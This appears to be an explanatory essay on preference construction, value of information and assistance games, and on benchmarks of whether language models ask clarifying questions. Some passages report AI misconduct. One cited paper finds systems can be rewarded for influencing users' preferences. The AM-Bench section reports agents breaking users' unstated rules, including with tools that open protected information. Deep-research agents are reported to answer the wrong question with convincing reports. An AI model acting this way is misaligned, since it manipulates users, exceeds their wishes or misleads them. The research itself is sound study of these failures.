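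Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, describe people as working out specific preferences from more basic values, since nobody can know what she wants in every possible situation. Baruch Fischhoff had argued in 1991 that people have ready answers to familiar questions and must derive answers to unfamiliar ones. On this view, the woman may be sure that she values her father's company and her own career, yet not already know how much of one she would give up for the other. Blair and colleagues drew on Fischhoff's 1991 article when they designed their system, which questioned people about apple-picking agents. They intended each user to keep revising until her view was stable. To save time in the experiments, they limited everyone to one round, so the researchers decided how long the reflection lasted.

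### Order effects among philosophers

If practice in careful thinking made people immune to the order and wording of questions, professional philosophers should be immune. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing one person to save five. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path. Instead of Push, some participants saw Drop, in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor.

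When Switch came first, 24% of participants rated Switch and Push as morally equal, compared with 45% when Push came first. The order was random, so these figures imply that at least a fifth of participants would have judged the pair differently in the other order. Philosophers showed order effects about as large as everyone else's.

The wording of the options had an even larger effect. Participants also chose between a safe program and a risky one for dealing with a disaster such as an epidemic. When the options were described by how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the risky program, compared with 32% when the same options were described by how many would be saved. By the same reasoning, at least 47% of the philosophers would have answered differently under the other wording. One possible defense of these answers is that people were responding sensibly to a difference in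 content, since "200 people will be saved" suggests *at least* 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the effect should then have been just as strong in the second scenario each person saw, but answers to that scenario moved toward an even split.

Half of the participants were asked to reflect. They had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49. The effects of order and wording were no smaller for them, nor were they smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions about them.

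Reflection changed participants' judgments. Among those told to reflect, 39% rated the two trolley cases as equal, compared with 54% of the others. But the judgments of those told to reflect still depended on which case came first.

This is good evidence that some training and a little extra thought don't remove order effects. It is weaker evidence about a month of reflection on one's own life, since 98 seconds is short and the cases involve imaginary strangers. Order also had no detectable effect on philosophers' support for a general principle about such cases (59% in one order and 62% in the other), though an earlier study by the same researchers had found a 16-point gap. But Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later studies confirmed the main finding about philosophers, and *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes order effects in moral decisions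 as widespread.

Order also affected some judgments more than others. On a seven-point scale, changing the order shifted the average rating of Push by 0.3 points and that of Switch by a full point. People who are horrified by pushing a man to his death will say so in any order. Order seems to matter more when people are less committed to a judgment, as is the case for a user who has not made up her mind.

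### Choosing between routes

Even if different ways of reflecting lead to different results, one of them might be the right way, and a predictor could aim at its result. Some ways are clearly bad. If someone lies to the woman about the salary, or she decides at three in the morning after a quarrel, the outcome doesn't have to count as her considered wish. But many ways that seem reasonable remain after these are ruled out.

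More information would narrow them down only partly. Her father's doctor can tell her how long he is likely to live, but even if she knew every relevant fact, she would still have to decide how to weigh his remaining years against her career.

She could instead choose for herself how to reflect. This has the advantage of using her own standards, but she may be as torn about how to decide as about the job, trusting her instincts on some days and a list of pros and cons on others. She may also pick a method that lets her avoid unwelcome thoughts, such as asking only friends who moved away and loved it. If a method she trusted implied that she should stop visiting her father, she could reasonably conclude that something was wrong with the method.

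Asking which route she would approve of after reflection is circular, because the answer depends on how she reflects. Two weeks with a career coach might convince her that she had been hiding behind her family, but if she spent them at her father's house, she might become convinced that the coach would have talked her out of what she cares about. A process that changes someone's values tends to change their opinion of the process too, so her approval afterwards is weak evidence that it was the right one.

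Defenders of full-information accounts can accept some of this. "Bald" has no exact boundary, yet some people are plainly bald. Similarly, every reasonable route might lead the woman to reject some options, such as taking the job and hiding it from her partner. One commenter on *Against utilitarianism* suggests that when equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, those lives are incomparable for that person. On that view, the correct prediction would be that the woman could go either way, rather than that she would decline.

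This reply keeps the first step of the argument but drops the idea that every considered wish is a definite yes or no. It seems the most plausible reply. It also means that a predictor helps least with the close decisions people most want help with.

### Choices that change the person choosing

Some decisions raise a further problem because they involve what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls *transformative experiences*. Her best-known examples are becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. A person can learn what such an experience is like only by having it, and it may also change what she cares about. Paul thinks a woman can't know before having a child how much the experience will be worth to her, so she can't weigh it against staying childless in the usual way.

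More reflection doesn't help, because she can get the missing knowledge only by having a child. Reports from parents help less than they seem to, since having children may have changed their standards. They may be delighted with lives they would have dreaded ten years earlier, and she has to decide whether that is a reason to want the same change.

With records of thousands of similar people, a statistical predictor may be able to forecast how satisfied she would be afterwards better than she could by imagining it. But it would be forecasting the satisfaction of the person she would become. If parents are mostly glad they had children and people without children are mostly glad they didn't, she could have accurate forecasts for both choices and still not know which to make. The predictor would also need a rule for weighing her present values against her possible future ones, and satisfaction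 data don't contain one.

Paul suggests that a person can choose based on whether she wants to discover what the new life, and her new self, would be like, which is something she can reflect on now. The suggestion won't cover every case, because people can know enough about some experiences to avoid them without trying them. Moving to another city for work is usually less drastic than parenthood, and she can visit first. Paul's problem is more serious for the patients whose wishes researchers try to predict, since few healthy people know what life with a severe brain injury would be like or what they would come to value in it.

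### Stable preferences and ranges of outcomes

Many preferences hold steady. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (2006), a study of how people value different states of health, found little evidence that reflection changed their preferences. It notes that two earlier lines of research point the same way, though a minority of people may develop their preferences while answering. It also found that individual variation had little effect on the group's overall values. This is reassuring for a health service that needs an average, but less so for someone predicting one patient's wishes, because that patient may belong to the minority.

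Basic values seem to last longer still. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026) chose life values for the experiments in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* because earlier research indicates that these change slowly, over years. Participants prioritised ten values, such as achievement, security and benevolence, twice within minutes. Their answers were more consistent when they repeatedly picked the most and least important values from short lists than when they put all ten in order. So the method affected how stable even these values appeared. Someone whose values never change may still have to choose between a city that better suits achievement and one that better suits benevolence.

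For wishes that are less settled, a predictor could report a range of outcomes instead of a single answer. It would estimate how likely she is to decline after each reasonable route, and combine the estimates:

P(decline) = Σ w(r) × P(decline | r)

Here r stands for a route, w(r) is the weight given to that route, and the weights add up to 1. If there are only two routes, she might decline with a probability of 0.95 if she started with her father's illness and 0.20 if she started with the work. With equal weights, the predicted chance that she would decline is 57.5%. It rises to 80% if the first route gets 80% of the weight, and falls to 35% if that route gets 20%. Someone has to set those weights, and the woman's history doesn't determine them unless the question is only which route she is likely to take. If she would decline with a probability of at least 0.9 on every reasonable route,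 the choice of weights hardly affects the prediction.

A single percentage can also reflect two kinds of uncertainty. "70% likely to decline" may mean that the predictor has too little data about her, in which case more could help. It may also mean that 30% of the reasonable routes lead her to accept, and no amount of data about her will change that. A useful predictor would report these separately. It could also identify which consideration decides the outcome, so that she knows what to think about.

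### The questioner's part in the result

A person who questions her instead of predicting her answer must also choose a route. *Knowing What You Want*, which Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein first published in 1980, describes a common assumption among researchers that careful questions neutrally measure values people already have. If people construct some of their preferences while answering, the questions help shape those preferences. Slovic and two colleagues later compared designers of surveys about the value of the environment to architects rather than archaeologists, because they help build the values they report.

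The same applies to doctors. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about shared decision-making, in which a doctor explains the options and leaves the main responsibility to the patient, which appears to protect the doctor from the charge of imposing a treatment. MacLean argues that if patients form their preferences while doctors explain and frame the options, doctors help shape those preferences. He says they should do so knowingly, without dominating the patient. He offers no simple rules for this, but thinks it requires more back-and-forth than the usual consent procedure.

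An assistant discussing the job would also have to choose what to ask first. It might ask whether she would regret leaving her father, or what she would enjoy about the work. Both questions are reasonable, but if her preference is still forming, the first may affect her answer to the second. The assistant could return to the decision later, ask the questions in reverse order, and see whether she reaches the same conclusion. If she doesn't, it should tell her that her answer changed before it writes either letter.

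## When is a question worth asking?

Some wishes are settled before the assistant asks about them. A user who needs to fly on Tuesday, for example, will give the same answer however the question is worded. In such cases the assistant only has to judge whether the answer will improve the result enough to justify interrupting the user. Decision theorists worked out a method for this in the 1960s, and by the 1990s software designers were applying it to office programs.

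### An assistant that reads email

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant that Horvitz's group at Microsoft built on top of the company's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, LookOut searched the text for the date and time of a proposed meeting. It could then open her calendar to the right day and fill in an appointment for her to check.

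Most emails have nothing to do with meetings, so LookOut first estimated the probability that the user wanted help with scheduling. It used a classifier that the developers had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and understood replies such as "yeah", "not now" and "go away". If the user didn't reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

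LookOut is an early example of a *mixed-initiative interface*, in which either the user or the machine can start an action or a dialogue. In a later essay, *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), Horvitz gives the example of a booking system that asks which city the user wants to fly to and a user who interrupts to add a side trip.

The 1999 paper lists twelve principles for such systems. Four concern the decision to step in. The automation should be clearly better than doing the job by hand, and the system should take into account that it may be wrong about the user's goal, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and use dialogue to settle the uncertainties that matter. A fifth is that the system should time its offers by what the user is paying attention to. Four more limit the damage from wrong guesses. The user should be able to start or dismiss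 the service easily, a wrong guess should do little harm, the system should do less when it is less sure, and the user should be able to finish or correct its work. The last three are that the system should be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from the user.

Doing less when unsure is often a good substitute for asking a question. If an email mentioned only "next week", LookOut displayed the whole week and let the user pick a day, rather than guessing or asking for one. An assistant drafting a job letter can similarly leave a visible gap for the start date.

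### When to act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected utility of acting is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

Here u(act, wanted) is the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of acting when she wants help. Doing nothing and asking have equations of the same form. Horvitz gives no numbers, but suppose the values are as follows:

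| | Help wanted | Help not wanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 | p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.15p |

Doing nothing when she wants help still scores 0.2 because she can open the calendar herself. Asking is never the best outcome, since she has to stop and reply even when the system has guessed correctly, but it is never very bad either.

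Asking becomes better than doing nothing where the two expected utilities are equal:

0.7 + 0.15p = 1 − 0.8p, so p = 0.3/0.95 ≈ 0.32

Acting becomes better than asking where:

p = 0.7 + 0.15p, so p = 0.7/0.85 ≈ 0.82

LookOut should therefore do nothing when p is below 0.32, ask when it is between 0.32 and 0.82, and act when it is above 0.82. At p = 0.5, asking is worth 0.775, doing nothing 0.6 and acting 0.5. If LookOut couldn't ask, it should switch from doing nothing to acting at about p = 0.56.

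Now suppose she is writing a difficult report and the interruption lowers both values of asking by 0.2. The expected utility of asking falls to 0.5 + 0.15p, and asking is best only when p is between about 0.53 and 0.59. If the interruption lowers both values by more than about 0.23, asking is never the best option, however unsure the system is. So a system that asks whenever it is unsure will ask too often, because sometimes a silent guess or no action is better for the user.

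The other values also depend on the situation. If she is in a hurry, doing nothing when she wants help is worse than usual. Reducing the value of doing nothing in that case from 0.2 to 0 lowers the threshold for asking from 0.32 to 0.26. If an unwanted calendar would cover what she is reading, acting wrongly does more harm, so the system should be surer before it acts.

A short delay can also make a question less disruptive. Horvitz's group recorded how long several people spent on a message before turning to their calendars. They spent more time on longer messages, up to a point where the time leveled off. LookOut used this pattern to wait until the user had probably finished reading.

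LookOut came with default values, which users could replace. They could also set the two thresholds directly, but Horvitz points out that doing so implicitly assumes some set of values. The same is true of a developer who tells a language model to ask whenever it is less than 80% sure.

### The value of an answer

LookOut could ask only one question, whether the user wanted help. An assistant with an open-ended request has to choose between many possible questions. It can compare them by their *value of information*, the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting.

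Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a formal definition for language models. Let θ stand for what the user wants, b(θ) for the probability that the assistant gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) for the value of action a if she wants θ. If the assistant acts now, it chooses the action with the highest expected value:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

If it asks question q and hears answer y, it revises its probabilities to b_y and chooses again. Before asking, it doesn't know which answer it will get, so it averages over the possible answers:

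V_post(b, q) = Σ p(y) × V(b_y)

The value of information is the difference:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

The assistant asks the question whose benefits most outweigh its drawbacks. If no question's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, the assistant acts without asking.

Suppose a user writes "book the flight to Portland". Based on what the assistant knows about her, the probability is 0.7 that she means Oregon and 0.3 that she means Maine. A correct booking is worth 10 to her and a wrong one is worth 0. Being asked a question reduces the value to her by 1.

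- Guess Oregon: 0.7 × 10 = 7
- Ask which Portland, then book: 10 − 1 = 9

The answer is worth 3 and asking for it subtracts 1, so the assistant should ask. If it were more than 90% sure of Oregon, guessing would be worth more than 9 and it should book the flight without asking.

Under the formula, a question can also be relevant but useless. Suppose the assistant asks whether she packed a raincoat. The two answers are equally likely, and one would raise the probability of Oregon to 0.8 while the other would lower it to 0.6. The assistant will book Oregon either way, so the expected value after asking is (8 + 6)/2 = 7, the same as before. The question has no value because the answer would change the assistant's belief but not the booking.

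Dong and colleagues compare this method with the common practice of asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. A fixed threshold doesn't account for what is at stake. If an assistant is 90% sure, removing the remaining doubt can add at most 0.1 when a correct result is worth 1, and at most 1 when it is worth 10. If each question subtracts 0.2, asking could be worthwhile only in the second case, even though the assistant is equally confident in both.

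The researchers tested this difference by mixing two guessing games. In one, a language model had to identify one of 100 animals, and a correct guess earned 1 point. In the other, it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis earned 10. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information method scored 5.01, and the best hand-tuned alternative scored 3.65.

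The method did poorly when the penalty for each question was high. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, while the best tuned alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, below the 0 scored by a model that never asked. With accurate probabilities, the method should on average do at least as well as never asking, so the model's estimates of how much its questions would help were probably too high. The models' stated probabilities also matched reality less well for diseases than for animals. The method therefore depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates, and overconfidence will lead it to wrong decisions.

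### Certainty about things that don't matter

Many systems choose questions by *information gain*, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), for example, scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal, to help the model use its tools correctly.

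Information gain and value of information can rank questions in opposite orders. In the Portland example, the assistant's uncertainty about the destination is about 0.88 bits. Suppose the airline also offers eight meals, and the assistant has no idea which one the user would like. Its uncertainty about the meal is 3 bits, so a system that maximizes information gain asks about the meal first.

But suppose the right meal adds only 0.2 to the value of the trip. A random guess is right one time in eight, so asking adds 0.2 × 7/8 = 0.175 on average. This is less than the 1 that the question subtracts, whereas asking about the destination adds 3. The assistant should ask about the destination and pick any meal.

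Value of information and information gain agree only in a special case. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows that value of information reduces to information gain if the assistant is rewarded for its own certainty about the user's intent rather than for the result the user gets. An assistant that chooses questions by information gain therefore acts as if its only goal were to become certain about that intent.

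*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this distinction built from 43 planning problems, such as scheduling drivers. In each problem, a person knows several facts missing from the assistant's records. Software that can find the best plan calculates how much each fact matters. It finds the plan that risks the smallest loss when the fact could be true or false, and the fact's value is the size of that loss. If the same plan is best either way, the fact is worth 0.

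A question has no value if its answer would not change the decision, even if the answer is bad news. In a candy-blending problem, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so asking about that price could not have saved any money. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so a planner should ask about it.

The researchers also paired many useful facts with useless ones that sound just as important. For example, one van's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but another van's 10:40 deadline doesn't. One of the four recent language models they tested asked almost no questions and learned almost nothing. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the useless ones before submitting a first plan. This small gap suggests that these three mostly asked about things that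 sounded important and seldom worked out what would change the plan. The gap disappeared on the largest problems.

### Acting first and correcting later

A wrong booking is worth nothing if the user is stuck with it. Often, though, she can tell the assistant that it made a mistake. Suppose she can have the Portland booking changed at a cost of 2, which covers her annoyance and any fee. Then acting first is worth:

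0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 9.4

This is better than the 9 from asking, because she would lose 1 every time the assistant asked, but would lose 2 to a correction only three times in ten, or 0.6 on average. Acting first remains better as long as she would lose less than about 3.3 from a correction. If the ticket is non-refundable and she would lose 5 by changing it, acting first is worth only 8.5, and the assistant should ask.

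This calculation assumes that she notices the mistake. If she doesn't notice until she is at the airport, the booking is worth 0. She has to catch at least five out of six wrong bookings for acting first to be as good as asking. A confirmation that reads "Portland, Maine" in large type makes this likely. A lukewarm sentence in an acceptance letter is much easier to miss, and if the employer has already read it, she can't take it back.

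She also has to explain what is wrong. This is easy when there are only two Portlands, since "no" leaves only one, but harder when a plan has dozens of parts. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person who knew the missing facts, in 79 sessions with a planning assistant. When the assistant proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact needed to fix it. A language model playing the same role left the fact out only 7% of the time, so tests that use models in place of people can make correction look easier than it is.

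Corrections still helped a lot. In the sessions with people, 33% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with about 8% of final plans, after at most two revisions. The participants had notes listing the facts and a tool that checked each plan, so they could spot mistakes more easily than most users can.

On longer tasks, mistakes usually take more work to correct as the task goes on. An assistant that has chosen the wrong Portland may go on to book a hotel, rent a car and invite people to dinner there. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats a question in the middle of a task as another value-of-information problem, in which the value of the answer depends on when the assistant asks. An early answer can save more work, but at the start the assistant may not know which details will matter. A later question may interrupt the user at a worse time.

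### Assistance games

These examples treat the user as a source of answers. An *assistance game* is a formal model in which an assistant serves a user's goal without being certain what that goal is. In this model, the user is also a player who can choose her actions to help the assistant understand her goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model under the name in its title.

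*Inverse reinforcement learning* is an older method, in which a machine watches what someone does and infers her goals. The researchers saw two problems with it. First, a robot shouldn't simply adopt the goals it infers. If it sees that a person wants coffee in the morning, its goal should be for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. Second, the method assumes she acts as efficiently as she would alone. But someone teaching a robot to make coffee should slow down, explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare beans.

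An assistance game addresses both problems by giving the person and the robot the same reward, which depends on her goal θ. Only she knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. At each step both can act, which changes the situation and produces a reward. The robot can earn more of this reward if it knows θ, so it benefits from learning θ and she benefits from teaching it, without anyone having to program a separate incentive to ask questions.

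In the paper's example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She first makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value equally likely. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that assumed she was acting as if alone would conclude only that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better by choosing an action that shows the robot how weak her preference is.

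Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current situation and its current probabilities for θ, without keeping the whole history of the interaction. This makes the model more practical, but finding the best strategy is still very hard in all but small games, and in an ordinary conversation θ could be almost anything a person can describe.

### REVOIR

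Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapted assistance games to conversation with a method called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It runs on top of an existing language model and needs no extra training. One of their test questions was "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?", which could refer to the 1947 film, the 1994 remake or versions made for television. REVOIR would handle it in four steps:

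1. The language model lists up to five things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 by how well it fits the conversation, and the program converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
2. The model drafts an answer and grades it against each meaning. The weighted average of these grades, minus the cost of reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. The model drafts five clarifying questions. For each question it plays the user once for every possible meaning, for example replying that she means the original film. It revises the weights after each imagined reply, drafts a new answer and grades that. The weighted average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
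4. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, REVOIR asks it, and starts again with the user's real reply. Otherwise it gives its answer.

The paper uses "value of information" to mean the total expected reward after an answer, whereas the usual definition subtracts the value of acting now. Both definitions lead to the same decision, because the paper's last step compares this total with the value of acting now.

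The user can set the penalty for asking a question. In the main tests with factual questions, there was no penalty for messages of up to 100 words from the assistant or 50 words from the user. Beyond those limits the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit. A 75-word reply from the user would therefore carry a penalty of 0.5, where a perfect answer scores 1. This penalty function is easy to adjust, but it gives ten short questions no penalty, which few users would do.

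When the user can correct an answer, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely meaning. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, as in the Portland example, the estimate would be 30%.

The researchers tested this on ambiguous factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small, fairly old model from Meta. With the most generous word limits, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions per conversation when its first answer was final. When the user could correct that answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and its answers were about as good. With the tightest limits, allowing corrections halved the number of questions, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. A method that asked until its uncertainty fell below a threshold did not ask fewer questions when corrections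 were allowed, and its total rose from 3.9 to 11.9.

Some models scored well on these questions without asking or being corrected. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often answered every version of the question at once, for example by listing all the actors who had played Santa. With some reasoning enabled, its direct answers beat every method that asked questions, because the grading didn't penalize length. For a question about a film, a list of four names may well suit the user better than a question about which film she means. But many requests can't be handled this way. For example, an assistant can't book a user flights to both Portlands.

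The main results come from a simulated household, where a robot makes breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these preferences the breakfast satisfies. Some of the people appeared in the material the methods could learn from, and others were new.

| Method | Familiar people | New people | Questions asked |
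|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Told all preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Some of this lead comes from prediction, because the examples were the familiar people's preference profiles and so included the correct profile for each of them. The 56.0% for new people is therefore the fairer figure. Without examples, REVOIR only matched the model that always asked, though it used two questions instead of 22.

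The way REVOIR stored its beliefs also made a large difference. In the versions above, it kept a separate probability for each preference, such as whether the person avoids dairy. When it instead kept weights for a few complete profiles, and had no examples, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about as many as an ordinary prompt. Separate probabilities make it easier to find one doubtful detail worth asking about. So the value-of-information rule doesn't fully explain the result, since it helped little when the beliefs were poor.

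Longer reasoning didn't have the same effect. In the test with factual questions, the researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with an ordinary prompt that let it think and then either ask or answer. Above the low reasoning-effort setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to check whether it had understood the question. They saw similar trends in two other small models. These aren't the strongest models available, so the finding may not hold for the ones people use most.

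In all these experiments, the replies came from a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user when an assistant is trained or tested. The researchers gave REVOIR a different model for imagining replies, so that it couldn't predict the simulator perfectly. Most of REVOIR's advantage remained even when the simulator brushed off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess".

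Nine people then read conversations from the factual test and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulator in 72 of 89 cases. When the simulator had accepted an answer, people agreed 90% of the time, but they would also have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected. Real users may accept an answer sooner than the simulator did, which would make acting first look better relative to asking extra questions. These readers didn't answer any questions themselves, so the study doesn't show how burdensome REVOIR's questions would be.

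REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, but some facts are useful only in combination. In one of Tang and colleagues' problems, a 25-minute limit on van rides makes no difference to an assistant that knows only the official records, but affects the plan considerably once the assistant knows the day's other changes. An assistant that values each question separately could decide that none is worth asking, even though two or three together would be.

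### Wishes that change with the question

All of this mathematics assumes that the user has a fixed wish before the assistant asks, and that her answer reveals something about it. This is easy to miss because the notation already assumes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as a set of "static reward parameters" that only the human observes. Ten years later, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that the human knows the objective.

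The assumption supports the result that a free answer can't make a decision worse on average. The assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this result, but only for questions that change what the assistant knows without changing how much the user values each action. If people construct some preferences while answering, some questions don't meet this condition.

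The woman with the job offer might accept or decline depending on whether the assistant asks first about her father or about the work, and she might be equally happy with either letter. The calculation would give both questions the highest score, since in each case the letter matches her wish at the end. It leaves out the effect of the assistant's choice of question, which would have settled where she will live.

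It can even favor the more leading question. A question that pushes her quickly to a firm answer makes her easy to serve, while one that leaves her thinking for a week lowers the expected value of any letter written today. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes this point about AI training in general. Developers who assume that preferences are fixed when they aren't can end up rewarding a system for influencing users in ways those users may not want. The paper compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each either risks undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use, so there may be no simple fix.

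*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) relaxes part of the assumption. In its model, a person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, as with a row of slot machines, and learns what she likes by trying them. The robot sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it. People who do better than others alone don't always do better than them with the robot's help, because the result also depends on how clearly their choices show what they have learned. The model fits a user who hasn't yet tried a city and could spend a weekend there. But the rewards are still fixed, so it doesn't cover someone who knows both cities well and has yet to decide how much her father's company should count.

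## Do language models ask when they should, and can they be trained to?

REVOIR runs a calculation on top of a language model to determine whether to ask. Without such software, whether a model asks depends on its training. In most tests so far, such models have answered or acted far more often than they have asked.

### How often models ask

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared what models do when given an ambiguous question with what they say about it. They used 1,000 questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, from AmbigQA, a trivia dataset that marks which questions have more than one reasonable reading. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

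The researchers gave the questions to ten models in two ways. In one test they simply asked the question, and a separate model classified each reply as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. In the other they asked the model whether the question was ambiguous. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
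|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

The last column shows that models almost never asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it also asked on 5.4% of the clear questions, so it wasn't distinguishing ambiguous questions from clear ones. When the researchers added Wikipedia passages to the prompt, most models asked even less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, although it couldn't learn from any passage which Annie the user meant.

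The "knowing" in the title is more doubtful. GPT-4.1 spotted three quarters of the ambiguous questions, but it also called half of the clear ones ambiguous. With ambiguous and clear questions weighted equally, the best of the ten models was right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may report ambiguity whenever it is told to look for it. Still, GPT-4.1 labeled most of the ambiguous questions correctly in one test and asked about almost none of them in the other, so a failure to notice ambiguity can't fully explain why it asked so rarely.

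Those models are old by now, and the stakes in trivia are low, because a reply can just name all three actresses. The stakes are higher when a model changes files or opens accounts. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on 48 computer tasks such as setting folder permissions. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. For example, one complete task asked for the number of lines in a file. The version with a vague goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal only named the file.

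The researchers ran every model inside four different harnesses, which are the programs that pass a model its instructions and carry out its actions. On the incomplete tasks, agents asked for information or permission in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% of runs in the fourth. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. When an assistant never asks, its harness may therefore be the cause.

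Agents also asked about some gaps in their instructions much more than others. With complete instructions, they finished the task without breaking any rules in 76.5% of runs. When the instructions left out the goal, that fell to 12.5%, partly because some agents stopped to ask and the researchers sent no reply. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished the work as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke an unstated rule the user had in mind.

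Huang and colleagues estimated how much replies would have helped by assuming that any agent that asked would then do as well as it did with complete instructions. The estimated success rate rose by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing. Missing constraints are harder to notice than a missing goal, because the instructions look complete and the agent still knows what to produce. The tasks included tools that opened protected information, and a careful assistant might have checked before using them, so failing an agent for breaking a rule nobody told it may be less harsh than it seems.

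Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied "deep research" agents, which search the web at length and write a report with citations. They began with the chat logs of three junior researchers who had reworded their requests after seeing a first answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request contained information missing from the first, most often a limit on scope such as a time period or place. The team then removed similar details from existing test questions.

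The three agents tested, one of them built on GPT-5.4, mostly showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing from the question. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports covered less of what the complete question called for, but the citations supported the claims about as well as they did with the complete question. A user could easily trust such a report because its claims check out, even though it answers the wrong question.

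Stating an assumption lets the user correct it, though in this case only after a long search. In three of four conditions, however, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports whose agents noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents noticed only the more serious gaps.

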